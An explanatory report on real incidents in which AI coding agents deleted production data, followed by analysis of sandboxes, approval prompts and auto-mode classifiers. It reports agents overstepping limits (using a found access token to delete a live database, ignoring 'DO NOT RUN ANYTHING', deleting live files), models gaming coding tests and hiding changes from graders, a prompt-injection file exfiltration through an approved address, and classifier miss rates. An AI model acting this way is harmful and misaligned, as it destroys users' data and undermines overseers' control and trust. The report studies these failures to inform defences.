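PocketOS makes booking software, mainly for car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude Opus 4.6. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane writes that on 24 April 2026 the agent ran into a login problem while working in staging, a rehearsal copy of the company's system. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data, using an access token, which works like a password for software, that it found in an unrelated file. The deletion took nine seconds and erased the live database and its regular backups.

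The agent's own account, which Crane published, quotes two of its rules. The first was an emphatic instruction never to guess. The second prohibited "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user had asked for them. Deleting a storage volume is not a command in git, a system for tracking versions of code, so the agent did not break the wording of the second rule.

Most people would see that the rule's purpose covered the deletion. When Crane asked, the agent recognised this too, and wrote that deleting a volume was far worse than the commands on the list. The agents that Sun and colleagues tested also recognised many of their own flaws on review.

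The agent also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. If that is accurate, a rule against touching live data would not have helped, because the agent didn't think it was touching any. The rule against guessing did apply, but the agent would have had to notice that it was guessing to follow it.

Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane had created it to manage web domains, and says Railway never warned him that it could also delete data. He complained that every Railway token was in effect unrestricted. Abdelwahab, replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says customers could already limit a token to one project or environment, but concedes that the token creation process didn't make this obvious. The limits he describes control where a token can be used, not what it can do there, so even a narrower token for managing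 the live site's domains could presumably have deleted the site's data.

Railway already had a more useful safeguard, but it covered only deletions made on its website. The company waited 48 hours before erasing those volumes, and customers could change their minds in that time. Deletions requested by a program took effect at once. Eleven days before the PocketOS incident, another customer had lost a volume this way, though not necessarily because of an agent. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee told the customer that such deletions were permanent.

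After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended its 48-hour delay on volume deletions to those requested by programs. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) presents this as protection against runaway scripts as well as overeager agents. The delay helps regardless of the agent's reasoning and causes little inconvenience, except that customers who want their data gone immediately have to wait. But the service may still go down until someone notices the deletion and reverses it.

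Crane wanted destructive requests to require a confirmation that an agent could not complete alone, such as a reply to a text message. This would also have prevented the outage, but it would interrupt automated deployment scripts, which run unattended and, as Abdelwahab notes, rely on Railway carrying out their requests immediately.

Railway recovered PocketOS's data, apparently in full, by 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Until then, people were arriving to collect cars from Crane's customers, who had no record of the bookings. Crane spent a day helping his customers reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

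Crane lists earlier complaints about Cursor, including one from December 2025 in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent ran more commands. By his account, a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in Plan Mode, which is meant to restrict the agent to reading until the user approves its plan. Users may therefore think a limit is enforced when it isn't.

### A test copy with links to live files

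In September 2026 a developer called Craig was using Claude Code on Windows to repair software that analyses historical stock-options data. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) reports that he told it to copy the files it needed, fix and test the copies, and leave the original environment unchanged. The first ten of his eleven repair tasks went well, and the last was to rebuild the test copy.

*«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) explains how that task went wrong. The existing script could not update the test copy in place, so Claude Code wrote a new one that deleted the old copy first. The old copy contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead somewhere else on the disk. The script followed these links and deleted the files they led to. In 103 seconds, it logged 55,550 deletions, of which 7,332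 were in the old test copy. According to Craig, the other 48,218 were live project files.

By the time Claude told Craig that it had broken something, the script had finished. The script had also damaged the project's Git history, so Git could still list thousands of file names but could not restore their contents. Craig had no up-to-date copy elsewhere. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes the history as unrecoverable. Neither Antipov nor InternetUA reports that Anthropic changed anything.

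Craig's instruction was clear, and Claude Code was probably trying to follow it. Deleting an old test copy to rebuild it was sensible, but the agent was mistaken about where the folders led. An agent that is willing to obey can still make that kind of mistake. A rule such as "never follow links when deleting" would have addressed it, but Craig would have had to foresee the problem to write one.

He could have made the live files read-only for the agent. Windows would then have refused the deletions, if it checked the permissions on the files themselves. A filter that checked only the text of each path might have allowed the deletions, because the paths appeared to lie inside the test copy. The drawback of read-only files is that someone has to lift the restriction or apply the finished repairs to the live software by hand.

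Claude Code's built-in sandbox might also have protected the live files, but Antipov notes that on Windows it works only with WSL2, which runs Linux inside Windows. Craig would probably have had to move his project there, which is a lot of work to expect from someone whose first ten tasks had gone well.

A recent backup would have been easier. Craig would have lost only the work he had done since making it, though it would not have stopped the deletion. Commenters on his Reddit post criticised him for not regularly sending his files to a service such as GitHub. The backup also has to be somewhere the agent can't delete it. An agent with a saved login to the backup service might be able to erase both copies, much as a single request removed PocketOS's database and its regular backups.

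A month earlier, another developer lost files in a case with no obvious prohibition. Sebastien Guillemot had asked Claude Fable for a script to clear up the temporary files that agents leave behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*. Claude wrote one and began reviewing its safety. Anthropic's software flagged the script as risky and switched to older models. The last of these, Opus 4.8, ran a test that deleted 700 GB of Guillemot's data, including a week's work. Running the test in a container with no access to his home directory would have prevented the loss. It would have caused him little inconvenience, since the script was meant to clean up temporary files.

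### Incident reports as evidence

These cases show causes of failure that a benchmark designer might not think of, such as a forgotten token or a link that leads out of a test folder.

Incident reports can't show how often such failures happen. Craig's ten successful tasks became public only because the eleventh failed, and nobody counts the sessions in which an agent respects a freeze. The commands that a sandbox blocks rarely make the news either, so we can't use the reports to measure how much safer its users are.

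For the same reason, the reports are a poor way to compare models. All four incidents involved Claude, counting Lemkin's Replit agent, which The Stack reports also ran on Anthropic's models. That might mean Claude is unusually likely to cross limits, or only that a lot of people use it for coding. Other companies' agents have attracted similar complaints. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user describes asking Codex to delete unnecessary files in a project folder and losing about 700 GB from across the drive. The story is plausible but is one person's recollection.

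Several articles can also rely on one person's account. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* based its account of the September incident on Craig's Reddit post, which is no longer available. InternetUA and SC Media UK retold TechRadar's story. Antipov also used the post and noted that nobody had independently confirmed the scale of the loss.

The evidence for the other two deletions is much better. Railway had reason to dispute Crane's story, yet it confirmed that the agent had found the token and that the deletion was immediate. Masad publicly acknowledged that Replit's agent had deleted live data. But outsiders still depend largely on Lemkin and Crane for what the agents had been told, which matters most for judging whether a prohibition failed.

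First reports can also be wrong about the damage. Crane published his article while he still thought three months of data might be gone. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an incident database entry with an AI-generated summary, lists "significant data loss". The entry is dated 27 April, the day Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Anyone who counts cases from such a database could record a temporary loss as a permanent one.

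## Where sandboxes fail and what they cost

Tighter limits on access would have prevented or reduced most of the losses in these incidents. But sandboxes fail too, and they make agents less useful. In May 2026 Anthropic described how it isolates Claude in three products and what had gone wrong. The company chose which failures to publish, but several are embarrassing enough to make the account credible.

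### Three ways to isolate an agent

In the claude.ai chat service, Claude runs code in a container on Anthropic's servers. A normal container is a process that shares the host machine's kernel, the core of its operating system, according to a University of Cambridge guide for its developers. Anthropic adds gVisor, which puts another layer of software between the code and the kernel. The container's files disappear when the session ends, and the code can't reach the user's computer. A mistake therefore does very little damage, but Claude also can't work on a project stored on the user's laptop.

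Claude Code runs on the user's own machine, where its sandbox relies on restrictions built into the operating system. The sandbox has to cover both files and the network, according to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*. Without network limits, a hijacked agent could send out any secret it can read, and without file limits it could tamper with the system and give itself network access. The basic sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start, so Anthropic also offers one that covers all of Claude Code, including its file tools and add-ons.

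Cowork, the agent for office work, originally ran in a virtual machine on the user's desktop. A virtual machine has its own kernel, files and processes, and this one could reach only the folder the user had chosen and Claude's settings folder. Passwords stayed outside the virtual machine. Anthropic wanted a stronger boundary because office workers can't be expected to judge shell commands. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether to enforce the limits on each command, so a persuasive attack or a careless click can let a command run without them. The first version of Cowork had no such process.

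| Design | What the code can reach | What the user has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Server container (claude.ai) | Temporary files on Anthropic's servers | Nothing |
| Operating-system sandbox (Claude Code) | The user's files for reading, the workspace for writing, approved addresses | Requests to go beyond the sandbox |
| Virtual machine (Cowork on a desktop) | Folders the user has connected, approved addresses | Which folders to connect |

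Anthropic has since moved most Cowork sessions to temporary sandboxes on its own servers, according to its *Claude Cowork architecture overview*. Existing desktop installations can still use the virtual machine.

### Data that left through an approved address

In January 2026 the security firm PromptArmor showed that an attacker could get a user's files out of Cowork (Willison 2026, *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*). Cowork's virtual machine could connect only to approved addresses, including Anthropic's own API, which programs use to access Claude and which Cowork needs to work. The API also stores files for any account holder. Instructions hidden in a document led Claude to upload the user's files to the attacker's account. The sandbox allowed the upload, as designed, because the API's address was approved.

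Anthropic now treats each entry on the list as permission to use every function available at that address, rather than as a safe destination, as it did before. Weichselbaum and colleagues found the same problem with trusted script hosts.

Suppose the company lets its sales dashboard contact the order system to fetch figures. If the same address also handles refunds and customer exports, the dashboard can request those too, unless the order system refuses. A separate address that serves only the figures would be safer, as would a read-only credential.

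Anthropic fixed this with a proxy (a program that passes on network traffic) that rejects any API request without the session's own token. The proxy had to run inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers couldn't distinguish Cowork's requests from any other customer's. This closes one route, but someone has to do the same analysis for every other approved address and repeat it whenever the service behind one gains a feature.

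Anthropic argues that defences inside the model couldn't have helped because there was nothing unusual for them to catch. That is convincing for its phishing exercise but less so here, because the instructions came from a document and conflicted with what the user wanted. Those defences have also improved a lot. Anthropic (2026) reports that on the prompt injection benchmark it now uses, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 83.2% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.1% of the time against its successor, Haiku 5.5. A better model would probably have stopped some attacks that this sandbox let through.

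### New parts around old software

Anthropic found that the isolation software it had taken from elsewhere worked in all three products, but the proxy it had built to enforce its list of addresses failed. The outside software included gVisor, the hypervisors that run virtual machines, and a Linux feature that restricts which system calls a program can make.

Claude Code had a similar weakness at startup. It acted on settings from a project folder before showing the prompt for the user to confirm that they trusted the folder. Anthropic received three reports of such flaws between mid-2025 and January 2026, and fixed all three by making the software wait for the user's answer.

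One company's experience over two years can't establish how often old and new software fail. Security researchers may also have focused on the new parts because they expected to find flaws there quickly. But the explanation is plausible, since attackers and defenders have spent many years finding faults in the older software. Google's Caja and websites' own filters did worse than browser-enforced isolation for much the same reason. Developers should therefore build on the isolation that browsers and operating systems already provide and add as little of their own as possible.

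A sandbox always needs some custom work, because no standard product can be preconfigured for the folders, addresses and helper programs each agent needs. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, written for Pillar Security by Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026), reports that agents in four products could affect the host computer through files that trusted programs later used.

### Harm inside the boundary

A sandbox doesn't prevent damage within the access it grants. Cowork's virtual machine protects the rest of the computer, but Claude can still ruin the files in the connected folder. Users can connect a folder as read-only, or allow writing but not deleting. The second setting would stop Claude from deleting a spreadsheet, but presumably not from overwriting it with wrong figures.

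Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's internal incident log. Claude deleted branches of a shared code repository after misreading an instruction, and it tried to change the structure of a live database. When someone asked for read-only access to billing records, Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. An agent that manages databases or accounts needs working credentials and a connection to them, so a sandbox that permits this access will usually permit such mistakes too.

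Isolation also can't stop a page from displaying a false number, as Schneider's result implies. Instructions and training can help here. In Anthropic's test of malicious coding requests, Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3%, compared with 66.6% for Haiku 4.5. It also helped with more of the legitimate security tasks, 98.9% compared with 88.7%, so it had not just become more cautious. Written instructions add to the effect of training. Anthropic found that the safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt improved Claude Mythos 5.1's handling of harmful requests, in both single messages and longer conversations.

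A prohibition also reduced cheating on coding tests. Anthropic gave models programming problems that they could pass only by gaming the tests. Claude Mythos Preview did so in 37.5% of cases without an instruction against it and 20.0% with one, according to *Claude Code*, a web page of notes on Anthropic's published results. The instruction lowered the rate from 45.0% to 37.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 40.0% to 27.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. All three models improved, but the size of the effect is uncertain. All six rates are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests that each may rest on as few as 40 attempts. A sandbox would not have prevented the cheating, because the models were allowed to edit the files they cheated with.

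People also take results out of the sandbox, usually because they wanted them for use elsewhere. A manager might set next year's budget from a dashboard's totals, or a colleague might run the finished script on a computer with no sandbox. They need to know what the model did, and a truthful summary from the model is one of the few protections available.

Anthropic has tested whether its models disclose hidden changes to code. During some training exercises, Claude had hidden such changes from the software that graded it. Anthropic later gave models the records of those sessions and asked them to summarise the work, but the request didn't mention the changes. Claude Sonnet 5.5 disclosed them 96.2% of the time. In about 4,100 simulated sessions, it also did better than Sonnet 5 on seven of eight kinds of misleading behaviour, such as claiming to have finished work that it had not done. These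 are good results, but someone who reads one of the other 3.8% of summaries has no way to tell that it leaves out the changes.

### What isolation costs

The most obvious drawback of a sandbox is that it stops some tasks from working. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability and any task that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. Anthropic rates the set-up effort as minimal for Claude Code's basic sandbox on a Mac and high for a virtual machine. Cloud sessions need almost no set-up, but they send the user's files to Anthropic's servers, which some companies won't accept.

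Isolation can also stop the whole product from working. In the first version of Cowork, Claude ran inside the virtual machine, so if the machine failed to start, the user couldn't ask Claude what was wrong. Anthropic moved Claude out and left only code execution inside. If the virtual machine fails now, Claude can still read files and search the web, but it can't run commands until the machine recovers.

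Anthropic says this change had minimal impact on security because the virtual machine still confines the code. That seems right for the code, but Claude now reads and writes files directly on the user's computer, under a permission system that Anthropic built into the application. Anthropic itself says that custom-built parts are the ones that tend to fail. Anthropic gave up some of the protection of well-tested software so that the product would start reliably.

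Anthropic also moved local add-ons out of the virtual machine. They had broken when the machine's software changed, and some had to communicate with programs on the host. Administrators can switch these add-ons off, but the virtual machine doesn't restrict the ones they leave on.

Running an agent in a virtual machine also hides its activity from security staff. Many companies install endpoint detection software, which monitors each computer for signs of an intrusion, but this software can't inspect activity inside a virtual machine, which looks like one large process from outside. Companies that tested Cowork complained about this. Administrators can export event logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

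Syracuse University's security assessment, *Claude Cowork*, lists the lack of central records as the most critical concern. At the time, Anthropic's audit logs and compliance tools didn't cover Cowork. Anthropic has since added Cowork to its compliance records, so a university could now find out after an incident what the agent had done. Endpoint detection software still can't monitor activity inside the virtual machine or in cloud sessions.

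### Approval requests and automatic reviewers

Human approval avoids most of these drawbacks, because a person can permit an unusual but harmless action that a sandbox would block. But it works only if the person reads the request. The 93% approval rate that Anthropic reported in May had risen to 97% by August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting work. Perhaps people are willing to review an agent's work when they are asked only once, about the whole task.

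Anthropic tested whether people read commands before approving them. It paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task, and partway through, the software replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers had little to lose on a stranger's project, so developers working on their own code may well do better, but the low stakes don't explain why the refusal rate fell as the session went on.

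Many users avoid the requests altogether. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

A sandbox can reduce permission requests, because a command that can't do much harm doesn't need approval. In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing cut these requests by 84%. The remaining ones should matter more, since most are for actions beyond the sandbox's limits, but Anthropic hasn't reported whether people read them more carefully.

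Auto mode leaves the remaining decisions to its classifier, which is also a model. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations because they could persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and withholds the contents of files and web pages because they could contain an attacker's instructions. A fast first check flags doubtful actions, and a slower one reasons about them. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent has to try another approach or ask the user.

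The classifier works from more than twenty written rules, such as a rule against sending internal data to outside services. These prohibitions are in ordinary language, but they avoid some of the weaknesses of a rule in the agent's own prompt because a separate step checks each action against them and software enforces the decision. A model still makes that decision, so the classifier's reliability can only be stated as a success rate.

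*How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier missed 17% of the overeager actions in its test set and so caught 83%, the figure Anthropic quoted in May. The set contained only 52 real actions, so the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks Claude to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

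Anthropic could have made the classifier stricter by using only the fast check, which missed just 6.6% of overeager actions but also blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Using both checks reduced the share of ordinary actions blocked to about 0.4%, but missed more overeager ones. Anthropic accepted the extra misses, presumably because users who are interrupted constantly would switch the classifier off.

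In the experiment with paid testers, the classifier did much better than people, blocking 89% of the dangerous commands however long the session lasted. It also seemed to do better in real use. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

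An outside test gave a far worse result. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes 128 scenarios involving company servers in which the user's permission was deliberately ambiguous. The classifier missed 81% of the dangerous actions, many of them changes to project files, which auto mode allows without running the classifier because version control can usually reverse them. The test therefore concentrated on the classifier's known weak points, so 81% is not an estimate of its performance in everyday work. But vague requests are common, and neither figure would justify letting the agent work unsupervised on a live database. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

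### Interfaces built from fixed parts

Developers can avoid much of the danger of generated web pages by not letting the model write their code. Google's *Introducing A2UI* (December 2025) presented an open format for doing this. The model sends a list of the components to display, with their contents and arrangement, and the application draws them with its own code. The components come from a catalog that the application's developers have approved, such as buttons, text fields and charts. According to its code repository, A2UI is an early public preview whose details may change.

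For the sales dashboard, the model might request a bar chart, a table of orders and a date picker. It couldn't write a script that sends the password to an outside server, because the format has no way to include one. If the developers wrote the table component correctly, a customer's name couldn't run as a script either. This is an allowlist in Ranum's sense, and the list can stay short because the developers decide what an interface may contain.

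The model can't control appearance or build anything the catalog lacks. If the sales team wants an unusual map of delivery routes, a developer has to write a map component first. For complex parts, Google suggests putting generated or third-party code in an isolated iframe next to the fixed components. Its demonstration is a game of Pong with a scoreboard made from catalog components. The developer then needs a sandbox again, but only for part of the screen.

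Fixed components also made answers less reliable in a test by Huang (2026), *Shorter Is Not Cheaper*, even though the models had less to write. Three Claude models and the smaller open model Qwen3-14B answered 20 requests for animated explanations of topics such as binary search, both as ordinary web pages and in a restricted format that Huang had designed. The restricted answers were 25% to 48% shorter when the models reasoned first, but no model finished significantly faster. After one chance to repair errors, 95% to 100% of the ordinary pages worked technically, and every model had a lower success rate in the restricted format. Qwen3-14B did especially badly in that format, where 17% of its answers passed every test of content, compared with 62% of its web pages.

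The models' training data presumably included vast numbers of web pages, but they had to learn Huang's format from the prompt. Training them on the format could remove much of the difference. Huang cites research in which a small model with 4 billion parameters produced valid A2UI for only 62% of requests, but came close to a leading model's quality after further training.

A catalog of approved components doesn't stop an interface from misleading people. *AegisUI* (Uddin and Hajira, 2026) gives the example of a button labelled "View invoice" that deletes the user's account. Every component is on the approved list and the format is valid. The button can do this only if the application lets the agent connect buttons to account deletion, so approving a component, like approving an address, allows everything that can be reached through it. Developers can restrict those actions, or have the application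 rather than the agent write the labels for the dangerous ones.

Uddin and Hajira also trained software to detect such interfaces. Their best detector caught 148 of 200 malicious examples and wrongly flagged three of 600 harmless ones. Swapped button labels were the hardest to catch, because the attacker changes only a word or two. All the examples were synthetic, and real attackers would adapt to the detector.

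A critic quoted by InfoQ (2026) expects generated interfaces to lead to impersonation. Fixed components could make that worse in one respect, because they use the application's styling. If an attacker gets the model to add a password field to the sales dashboard, the field will look like the company's genuine login form.
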